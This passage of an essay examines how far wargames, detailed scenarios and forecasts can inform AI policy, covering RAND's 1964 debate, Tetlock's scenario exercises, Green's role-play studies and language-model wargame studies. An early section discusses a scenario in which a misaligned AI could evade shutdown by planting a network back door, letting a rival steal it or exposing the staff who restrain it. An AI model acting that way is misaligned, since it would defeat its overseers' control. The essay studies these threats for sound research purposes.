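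The correction also doesn't account for anything that all the games have in common. If every game uses a script that starts nine months before superintelligence, comparing the games can't show how the starting date affected the outcomes, and some games would have to be run with a different date to find out.

American war games about Vietnam in the 1960s are a better case, because the players, situation and design changed from game to game. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, the findings were still remarkably consistent. The games pointed to a long and bloody war, one of them in 1962, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Agreement like this is stronger evidence than the same number of repeats of one game. But the players may have shared sources and assumptions about Vietnam, and people remember these games partly because the war went as the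 games had suggested.

### Moves that nobody made

A count of zero can also mislead. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff discover that Agent-4 is misaligned, and in one ending they lock it out of its shared memory and regain control. A reader asked why Agent-4 didn't anticipate this and act first. It could have planted a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or exposed wrongdoing by employees who wanted to restrain it.

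Kokotajlo replied that none of this had happened in the team's games, but allowed that this might be because the players lacked imagination. He agreed that the strategies were plausible but wasn't sure they were low-risk, and he called the objection the best the team had received.

Suppose a move occurs in none of 30 independent games. The 95 percent interval for how often players like these make it then runs from zero to about 12 percent. That is fairly informative about the players, but it doesn't show whether the move is a bad strategy or one that nobody thought of. An AI that is better than people at planning might think of it every time.

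The organisers could find out by giving a randomly chosen half of the AI players a list of these strategies before the game. If those players used the strategies and did much better, earlier players had failed to think of them. If they still rejected the strategies, Kokotajlo's doubt about the risks would have more support.

### The argument between Levine and Schelling

Analysts at RAND argued in 1964 about whether crisis games are evidence of anything. Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the issues were still relevant when he republished the drafts as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

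Levine objected that a game combines "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". The organisers invent a future that may differ greatly from the present, and the players differ from the officials they stand in for. He also thought that people who had played one scenario would come to feel it was probable, because it had become more real to them than the scenarios they hadn't played. And he expected that if anyone could read a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion, someone probably would.

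Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended games for what they can produce. He defined a game as needing at least two groups that make decisions separately, without access to each other's plans or intelligence. Such groups can misread a signal, call a bluff or make a threat that the other side doesn't notice. A single analyst or a team that works together can't do this, because they already know what each side means.

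He compared a game's designer to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it, so he has to show the picture to somebody else.

In answer to the point about invented history, Jones said he thought organisers could get a reasonable scenario for three or four years ahead by starting from the day's newspapers and adding only the equipment of the future. He said only that he could think of worse ways to decide what weapons to buy, such as refighting the last war. His method suits AI less well, because the future equipment is the most uncertain part of an AI scenario.

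Levine was right that the number of games that end in war doesn't estimate the chance of war, and Schelling's defence doesn't show otherwise. But a single game is enough to show that a signal can be misread, and Levine's objections don't refute that.

Schelling's hidden face also suggests a more useful count, the number of teams that notice a gap in a draft policy. In the invented draft pause, the second clause lets an AI monitor the computers it runs on, and the drafter can't tell how easy that gap is to miss. If 20 teams of officials read the draft and three noticed the gap, the 95 percent interval for the share of such teams that would notice it runs from 3 to 38 percent. The drafter would then know that most such teams miss the gap and that the clause needs rewriting. This count is much closer to the real world than a count of AI victories, because the players are the kind of people who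 would read the real draft, and they are doing the same task.

### What repetition can support

Repeated games are most useful for comparisons. The organisers change one condition, keep everything else the same and assign players to the two versions at random. The groups may still differ in temperament and expertise, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

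RAND had the beginnings of this before the Cold War ended. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) describe a crisis game they designed to be rerun with key variables changed. It also needed a system for recording play, which traditional games of this kind usually lacked.

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, in *Next-generation wargames* (2018), took the idea further by treating games as a source of experimental data. Members of the same team built SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear deterrence that can collect data from thousands of plays. Researchers build such games partly because real crises are complicated and rare, a problem Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues call the "complexity-scarcity gap". Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022), likewise recommend games for studying rare events and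 subjects where evidence is hard to observe.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a good example of such an experiment. The researchers divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, which played advisers to the US president during a crisis near Taiwan. Each team had a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers randomly varied its accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and each team learned either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to keep the status quo.

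China's attitude affected what the teams recommended, but the researchers found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. The first finding shows how such experts respond in this game. It is less certain that accuracy and training had no effect, because there were only 48 teams. If half the teams had well-trained crews, and training raised the share that chose some action from 50 to 75 percent, an experiment of this size would miss the effect more than half the time.

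An AI policy researcher could test the draft pause in the same way. Suppose 20 groups played with working verification devices and 20 without, and the pause held in 14 games with the devices and six without them. The difference would be 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 68. That would be good evidence that the devices help players keep the agreement, but not that a real pause has a 70 percent chance of holding, because the organisers also chose the timetable, the rules and everything else that makes cheating tempting.

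Forty games, each with a dozen players for four hours, would take 1,920 hours of players' time, which is probably the main reason such experiments are rare. Reddie's lecture slides from ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, list other obstacles: notetakers often collect data only incidentally, and organisers may treat the design as intellectual property, so nobody else can repeat the game. Online games are cheaper, but thousands of serving officials are unlikely to sign up.

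Organisers with fewer games can at least check which assumptions the result depends on. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2023 that it had run a war game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times with different assumptions. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on every side, but China won when the United States stayed out. The designers decided how many runs to give each set of assumptions, so the share of runs China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war. The runs are useful because they show that American intervention can reverse the result, so readers who doubt that the US would intervene can see how much that doubt matters.

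### When language models play

Language models can play in place of people, so researchers could quickly run the draft pause a thousand times. If the AI side won 560 of those games, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate would be only 53 to 59 percent. But that interval applies only to games played by that model with those instructions, and it doesn't show what governments would do.

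Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Depending on the model, they used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 percent of their games. Without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its own. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. Anybody who had run only one kind of game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was the better strategist. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

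Some of the most alarming counts partly reflect the game's rules. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and a rule for random accidents raised it to the maximum. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions that the findings don't extend to the real world, because governments in the scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation.

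*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports quite different results. Its nuclear-armed AI players were in a border dispute, and they avoided war even after one side received extra tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the objective matters more than the model's character, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell the two explanations apart. Their players also made free-form moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list.

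They also criticize games with human players. Most of the wargames they reviewed that were presented as analytical use few runs, don't properly measure statistical significance and lack enough control games. They think games also push players to act when real officials might wait.

### Comparisons with people

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same Taiwan game as their experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The more capable GPT-4 matched them on ten actions, and GPT-4o on nine. The models' simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with short statements and hardly any disagreement. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the teams did. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

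Newer models don't clearly do better. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with students on American MBA programmes in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would produce agreement of about 17 to 33 percent. This makes the models unsuitable for predicting what the students would do after the first round. It doesn't show that the models played badly, because the students weren't experts and two groups of students would also have disagreed with each other.

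The models in that study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and showed little adversarial reasoning. Payne's models bluffed and threatened, and in 21 games they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The two studies used somewhat different model versions, but their set-ups also differed. A researcher could get either conciliatory or aggressive play by choosing the game. The role can matter too. Earlier work summarised in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States.

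Language models predict people's responses well on some tasks. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of model simulations, cites a test on 70 survey experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. But a survey experiment asks many people one question and averages their answers. In a crisis game, each move changes the situation for the next, so prediction errors can build up, and one unusual player may decide the outcome.

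Models also vary less than people do, so a thousand runs may produce only small variations on one idea. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants thousands of runs to find surprises. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that models' strategies clustered tightly, while human strategies varied widely, in tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests. The problem may be worse with more capable models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarises research in which models became more deterministic as their abilities increased.

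Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, studied a game closer to AI policy. Two companies race to develop AI and choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe work moves a company forward one and a half steps instead of one, but it adds to the risk that the winner loses everything. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which it has a 20 percent chance of ending each round, so the players can't plan for a last round.

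Pham and colleagues checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some models recalled the rules well but had trouble keeping track of the race or calculating what a choice was worth. Changing the required answer format could also change the models' later choices, even though the game stayed the same. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. The researchers counted each race, rather than each decision, as one independent result because decisions within a race depend on earlier ones. A race with two companies and an average of nine rounds produces about 18 decisions, so 9,000 decisions provide only about 500 independent results.

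### Uses for the thousand runs

In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever conduct one common kind of wargame as well as professionals do. Human players forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and know less than a model does, and Cohen thinks a game should reproduce these traits too. "Ever" is a strong claim about a technology that changes this quickly. But Cohen also points out that professional designers usually care more about how a game unfolds than about how it ends, and collecting many outcomes doesn't replace studying how games unfold.

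Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame with language models should inform policy unless its makers can show, in a form others can audit, that relying on it is safe. One worry is that a model that plays and adjudicates decides both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Another is "decision laundering", one of five failure modes Matlin identifies. Matlin would use open-ended games to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

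If a government plans to let an AI system advise its officials during a crisis, a thousand games with that system are direct evidence about how it would advise them, provided that the instructions and situations resemble those in actual use. League and Dawson want AI systems in wargames partly for this reason.

Models can also search a draft policy for loopholes. A thousand runs of the draft pause might turn up a way to cheat that no human player had thought of, and a lawyer or an engineer could then check whether it would work. A loophole has to appear in only one run to be checked, so how often it appears doesn't matter.

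## Putting a probability on a detailed scenario

A government deciding whether to pay for verification devices wants to know whether the draft has loopholes and how likely a lasting pause is. People who have just read a good scenario tend to overestimate such probabilities.

Under the conjunction rule, several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone, because every future that contains both A and B also contains B. To find the probability of a whole chain, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each step given the steps before it. Ten steps at 90 percent each give about 35 percent, and ten steps at 80 percent each give about 11 percent. For a ten-step chain to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93 percent likely.

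The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Critics sometimes forget this and multiply ten estimates that don't take the earlier steps into account. If the steps make each other more likely, the result will be too low.

### Why detail persuades

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the suspension and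 invasion together. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

The forecasters did the same with oil. They put the probability of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 percent. Students rated a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America as less likely (2.2 percent) than a California earthquake that caused such a flood (3.1 percent).

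Each forecaster saw only one version. As the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, this means people can't have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". It also means that no forecaster contradicted himself. The first group may not have thought of Poland, in which case the scenario reminded the second group of a real danger and 0.14 percent was too low. The experiment shows only that the two averages can't both be right. The invasion never happened, but that hardly helps to choose between two estimates below half a percent.

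In other tests, people did contradict themselves. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second question. Confusion about the word "probable" does not fully explain such errors, because people also made them when betting. In a game with a $25 prize, 65 percent of the students who played for real money bet on a sequence of die rolls that contained a shorter sequence they could have bet on instead.

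One explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A diplomatic break is fairly likely if the Soviet Union invades Poland, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. Tversky and Kahneman also found that mentioning a motive makes an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act, is fairly likely itself and would not have occurred to the reader. Skilled scenario writers look for such motives, so a better-written scenario may mislead its readers more.

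Tversky and Kahneman noticed another bias that matters for policy. A careful plan can succeed through a series of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can also fail in many ways that each look unlikely. Readers will therefore tend to overrate the plan's chance of success, even if success and failure are equally probable. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary planning.

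People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project warns about vivid stories for this reason, and the heuristic affects writers as well as readers.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some support, *s*, in the judge's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). Splitting A into specific cases usually raises its total support, even though the event is the same.

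Suppose "the pause holds" has a support of 3 and "the pause collapses" has a support of 2 (invented values). The judged chance of collapse is 2/5, or 40 percent. Now the organisers replace "collapses" with three cases: China cheats, a new American president withdraws, or the two countries fall out over Taiwan. If these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the total is 3 and the judged chance of collapse rises to 50 percent. The theory doesn't determine which figure is closer to the truth. The list may have brought real dangers to mind or made unlikely ones vivid. An organiser can raise the judged chance of collapse by splitting up only the failures, or lower it by splitting up only the successes.

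### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their fields. Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily, generally made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

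Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence, so Tetlock tried them on some of his experts. One exercise was about whether Canada would break up and another was about the Japanese economy, according to the economics website Econlib (2006). Collins describes the Canadian exercise in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100 percent. They then gave probabilities for many more specific futures, which combined election results for the separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The new probabilities added up to 158 percent on average, and to 209 percent among the foxes.

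LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, that the effect was larger for specialists than for people judging a subject outside their field. It was also larger for scenarios about change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. This is worrying for AI policy exercises, which mostly ask specialists to imagine drastic change.

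Vividness may explain only part of the excess, because people also find it hard to use very small numbers. If an expert never goes below 5 percent, the probabilities they give to 20 specific futures will add up to at least 100 percent, even if none of those futures is vivid.

Consultants usually end the exercise by making people adjust their figures until they add up to 100. This doesn't undo the damage if the exercise has inflated some outcomes more than others. Suppose an expert starts with a 20 percent chance that Canada breaks up and 80 percent that it doesn't, and after the exercise the specific futures add up to 70 and 88 percent. Scaling these down gives about 44 and 56 percent, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. (These figures are invented, except for the total of 158.)

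Collins similarly reports that after adjusting, the foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the hedgehogs' scores stayed the same because they dismissed scenarios that didn't fit their theories. But this stubbornness has a drawback. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts with strong theories were also more likely to reject the idea that past events could easily have turned out very differently.

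There is stronger evidence that scenarios made the probabilities incoherent than that they made forecasts less accurate. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. Canada stayed together, so an exercise that raised the estimated chance of a break-up was bound to worsen the accuracy scores. If Quebec had seceded, the same increase might have made the forecasts look more accurate.

Tetlock continued to use scenarios in his later Good Judgment Project, which trained volunteer forecasters for less than an hour a year, some in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. The scenario course taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100 percent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, considers the training a rare case in which teaching people about their biases improved their judgement.

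### Many paths to one outcome

A low probability for one exact path doesn't make the outcome unlikely. If ten mutually exclusive paths lead to a lasting pause and each has a 3 percent chance, the pause has a 30 percent chance. The real future will also look improbable in detail. Any exact sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, but the chance of at least four heads is 83 percent, so the improbability of one example sequence is not a reason to reject a prediction of at least four heads.

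This reply works if the improbable details are incidental. Plan A gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments adopt the plan "or something like it". That estimate covers many possible histories, so there is no reason to lower it because the story has China building data centres in Canada, provided the deal could work with data centres somewhere else.

The reply fails if every path depends on the same weak step. Suppose all ten paths need verification devices by 2029, and the writer gives the devices a 20 percent chance of being ready. The pause then can't have more than a 20 percent chance, so the ten estimates of 3 percent, which add up to 30 percent, can't all be right. The writer has to lower them or find a path that doesn't need the devices. Saying that the pause could happen some other way works only if somebody can describe another way that avoids the weak step.

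The paths also must not overlap. If an accident and an election can both happen before China signs, adding the probabilities of "China signs after an accident" and "China signs after an election" would count some futures twice. Small errors add up too. If ten paths each have a 1 percent chance and the writer rounds each up to 3 percent, the total rises from 10 percent to 30 percent, much as in Tetlock's exercises.

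### Turning a story into questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in Foreign Affairs in October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) propose that governments combine scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. The scenarios describe a range of futures, and forecasters then answer short-term questions that indicate which future is becoming more likely. Good Judgment, in a piece with the same title, quotes the article's promise that policymakers could "make shrewd bets about tomorrow, today". Good Judgment sells forecasts of this kind, and Tetlock helped found it, so it isn't neutral about the idea.

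Questions precise enough to score forecasts against tend to be narrow. In *Future Indices*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, quotes Tetlock and two colleagues as saying that the necessary precision "precludes asking 'big' questions". The solution is to ask several small questions that together bear on the big one. CSET's pilot project Foretell did this for technology and security, starting with broad scenarios and asking a crowd of forecasters about specific near-term events.

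Treasurers Roundtable's slide deck *Strategic Foresight* (2021) calls such clusters signposts and says each question must pass the "clairvoyance test". Someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Choosing the questions is harder than wording them. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, developed "conditional trees" to help choose them. An expert names events that would change the probability of some distant outcome, then estimates how likely each event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. *Conditional Trees* (2024), by the forecasting website Metaculus, describes a study whose ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus invited the public to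 answer this question and four others that the study had found especially informative.

A question about an earlier event is informative if its answer would change the forecaster's probability for a distant outcome. Suppose the outcome has a 10 percent chance and the event has a 20 percent chance. If the outcome's probability would rise to 30 percent with the event and fall to 5 percent without it, the event is worth watching. If it would stay near 10 percent either way, watching the event would add little to the forecast.

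The researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made conditional forecasts. By this measure, the questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, although eight people is a small group. The measure also depends on how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2100 whether those changes would be justified.

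Conditional questions can also show where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's set of conditions and filling in one's own probabilities. If Friedman and Kokotajlo did this for Plan A, they might find that they agreed about the devices and that almost all of their disagreement was about Congress.

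### Three questions on a US–China agreement

For the draft pause, for example, the researcher first uses the dependency list to mark the steps that the policy can't do without. Suppose the verification devices must work, both governments must sign, and the agreement must last. The story can still include who wins the American election and what causes the first public alarm, but these details don't need probabilities.

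Each marked step then becomes a question with a date and a definition of "yes". The forecasts below are invented.

| Question | What counts as yes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a monitoring device pass a joint test by 31 December 2027? | American and Chinese engineers both sign a report that it detected a forbidden training run in a working data centre | 40 percent |
| 2. Will both governments sign a pause by 31 December 2029? | Both publish a signed text that limits AI training and admits each other's inspectors | 15 percent if the device passed, 5 percent if not |
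| 3. Will the pause last two years from signing? | Neither side withdraws or suspends it, and inspectors visit data centres in both countries each year | 50 percent if the device passed, 30 percent if not |

The path in the story, where the device works, has a probability of 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.50, or 3 percent. The forecasters also have to add the path where the device fails and the governments sign anyway, perhaps relying on Kokotajlo's inspectors and switched-off chips. Its probability is 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.9 percent, which brings the total to about 4 percent. This total excludes a pause signed in 2030 and a pause without inspectors, each of which would need its own question.

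To limit the story's effect, the researcher can use Tversky and Kahneman's design. Half the forecasters read the scenario and answer the three questions, while the other half answer only whether the two countries will sign such a pause by the end of 2029 and keep it for two years. If the second group answers 1 percent, either it has overlooked something or the story has persuaded the first group. The two groups can then compare reasons. Asking for counts also helps, such as how many of 100 futures would include a signing, and how many of those would include two years of inspections. In the heart attack problem, asking about 100 men instead of percentages reduced the share of students who broke the conjunction rule to 25 percent, and also asking how many of the men were over 55 reduced it to 11 percent.

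The first question is a good signpost. If the device passes its test, the chance of a lasting pause rises from about 4 percent to 7.5 percent, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 1.5 percent. Officials can also react before the end of 2027. They could decide now to shift work to the weaker agreement based on inspectors and existing records if forecasters in mid-2027 put the chance of passing below 15 percent.

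The same figures may overstate the value of a crash programme. On those figures, raising the chance of a successful test from 40 to 70 percent would raise the chance of a lasting pause from 3.9 to 5.7 percent. But a conditional forecast is what one should expect after learning that the device works, which may differ from what making it work would cause. American and Chinese engineers are more likely to pass a joint test if their governments already want a deal. Some of the gap between 15 and 5 percent would then come from the governments' attitudes, and a programme that improved only the device would achieve less. A further question about whether the two governments have opened formal talks by a given date would help separate the effect of the device from that of the governments' attitudes.

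Most of the conditional forecasts will also never get a score. The answers to the third question can be scored only if the governments sign by the deadline, and on these figures the chance of that is 9 percent. Officials would have to judge the forecasters mainly on the first question and on others that resolve soon.

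## How forecasts from scenarios and role play have scored

Most forecasts about a US–China pause will never be scored, but researchers can test whether role-playing a conflict helps people predict its outcome. They disguise a real dispute that has ended, then ask people who don't know the result what the parties decided.

Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) describes a role play at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company. In 1999 the government split the rest of the state generator into three competitors, and Contact had its executives play the managers of the generating companies. The executives' behavior in the role play differed so much from what they expected in the real market that the company ignored the result. A manager later told Green that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened. Because this was one person's memory of a single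 exercise, Green set up a controlled comparison.

### Role players against game theorists

Green compared three ways of predicting the decision in a conflict. Some people, mostly students, read about the conflict and used their own judgement. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, made predictions from the same material. Other participants, also mostly students, each read one role, formed groups and acted out the dispute, usually for an hour or less. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. A role-playing group's prediction was the decision it reached, or the one its members thought it would have reached with more time.

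The first study used six conflicts. Green then dropped one of these and added three conflicts of types that game theorists had tried to predict before. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct in the combined results from Green (2005), *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role players |
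|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company managers disagree about new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
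| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by unaided judgement, 101 by 23 game theorists and 105 by role-playing groups. The role players did best in all eight conflicts. If they and the game theorists were equally good, the chance of the role players beating the game theorists in all eight would be 1 in 256. This calculation counts each conflict as one result because groups that played the same dispute aren't independent.

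Combining the groups' decisions made the forecasts much more accurate. The most common decision among the role players was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator Scott Armstrong asked 77 people how accurate each method would be. The median guess was higher for game theorists (50 percent) than for role players (40 percent).

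Role play can also warn of an outcome that most players don't reach. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalls a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement gave a 12 percent chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role play gave 42 percent. The parties did cancel it. The majority result in the role play pointed to a deal, but a 42 percent risk would have been reason enough to prepare for a cancellation.

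### How far to trust the result

Eight conflicts is a small sample, as Green acknowledges, and he and Armstrong chose them. Researchers tend to pick disputes that make good stories, which often have surprising endings. There are signs of this in the table. People who relied on their own judgement were right 5 percent of the time about the artists and 15 percent about the appliance maker, far less often than if they had guessed at random, so those outcomes were surprising.

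Armstrong and Green both checked whether the role players' advantage came from the hard cases, and found that role play reduced errors by about as much in the easy conflicts as in the hard ones. This check is reasonable, but it can't show how role play would do on an ordinary sample of disputes. For most of the conflicts, the researchers also listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over, whereas someone forecasting an unresolved dispute would first have to think of the right option.

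The conflict that Green dropped was about how a drug company's board would respond to a dispute over one of its products. Game theorists were right about it 84 percent of the time and role players 76 percent. Armstrong argued that the case should be excluded because the consumers on the other side weren't represented, so the parties couldn't interact. He had already proposed that role play suits conflicts with interaction, but he recalculated the averages after seeing the results. This cut the game theorists' score from 37 to 28 percent, about the same as chance. The role players scored much higher on average with or without the case.

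The game theorists' forecasts may not show what game theory can do. Green wrote to 558 people, and 21 sent back forecasts, unpaid, after spending about 40 minutes on each conflict. There is no evidence that any of them built a formal model. Green replies that experts who thought a model would help could have built one. Still, the comparison is with game theorists' opinions, and he agrees that a study requiring models would settle the question.

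Nearly all of this evidence also comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. Armstrong supplied the role-play results for four of the six conflicts in the first study. He then handled the paper for the journal, and writes that he promised to accept it if the reviewers' comments were reasonably answered, because he expected the reviewers to reject it. He was open about this, and he asked for someone who believes in game theory to repeat the work. Green replied to the other commentators in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002), where he maintains that their concerns don't threaten his conclusion. The 2005 study tested that conclusion on new conflicts, but Green ran it himself, so it isn't the independent replication Armstrong wanted.

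Despite these reservations, the studies are the best evidence that playing a conflict can help predict it. They also limit the argument against counting game outcomes. Six of the ten groups that played the football dispute reached the real result, a long strike, so in that case the count was some guide to what the actual owners and players would do.

Levine's objection to invented history applies to AI games but not to these studies, in which the parties, their demands and the events up to the moment of decision were real. Role play should therefore be most useful for prediction late in the process, when two governments have a draft agreement and the question is whether they will sign it. It should be much less reliable three years earlier.

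Working systematically from similar past conflicts also beats guessing. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, experts who did this were right 45 percent of the time. The method needs fewer people than a role play, but a pause on AI development has few close precedents.

### Imagining the other side

Scenario writers usually imagine what each government would do, one after another, instead of playing out the scenario. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested something close to this by asking people to think about how each party would see the situation before predicting the decision.

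Thinking about the parties' roles without acting them out hardly improved forecasts. Over nine conflicts, 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom the researchers counted as experts, made 101 forecasts and were right 31 percent of the time. A group of 103 novice undergraduates was right 33 percent of the time, and guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. Groups of other novices who acted out the roles with one another were right 60 percent of the time.

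This result fits Schelling's argument that someone who thinks for both sides already knows what each side means. In a scenario like AI 2040: Plan A, it gives the most reason to doubt the parts in which one government responds to another, and much less reason to doubt estimates of how many chips inspectors could find. The comparison is a little unfair to scenario writers, who can spend months on a question and send drafts to specialists. In Green's studies, game theorists who took longer didn't forecast better, but the times they spent differed only by minutes.

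### A history of 2026 from 2021

No comparable experiment exists for long AI scenarios, but there is a record of how a few of them have turned out. The best known of these scenarios is "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year vignette that Kokotajlo published in August 2021.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader's post, grades 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. The post's totals contain an addition error, so the table's bottom row adds up the yearly figures instead.

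| Year | Totally correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Totally incorrect | Share totally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78 percent |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50 percent |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44 percent |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54 percent |

The grader found this impressive, and it is, for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT existed. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander goes further, saying a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is not an outside judge, since he helped write AI 2027. The share of correct claims fell each year, as expected when later events in a story depend on earlier ones.

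The claims people cite most often are technical or close to it. AI 2027's website credits the 2021 post with predicting models that reason in written steps, systems that use more computing power for each answer, and training runs that cost $100 million. It also lists American export controls on AI chips, a correct prediction about politics. The post's predictions about society look weaker. It predicted that AI propaganda would play a large part in politics, but one of AI 2027's authors has since acknowledged that such propaganda has been less effective than people feared.

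Some of the claims are hard to grade. Kokotajlo predicted that in 2024 the hype would start to fade because the unrealistic expectations of 2022 and 2023 hadn't come true, and that chatbots would already have captured most of their likely users. One reader thought this was completely right, but someone who looked only at the number of users could reasonably disagree. The passage would fail the clairvoyance test because it makes several claims at once and gives no number for any of them.

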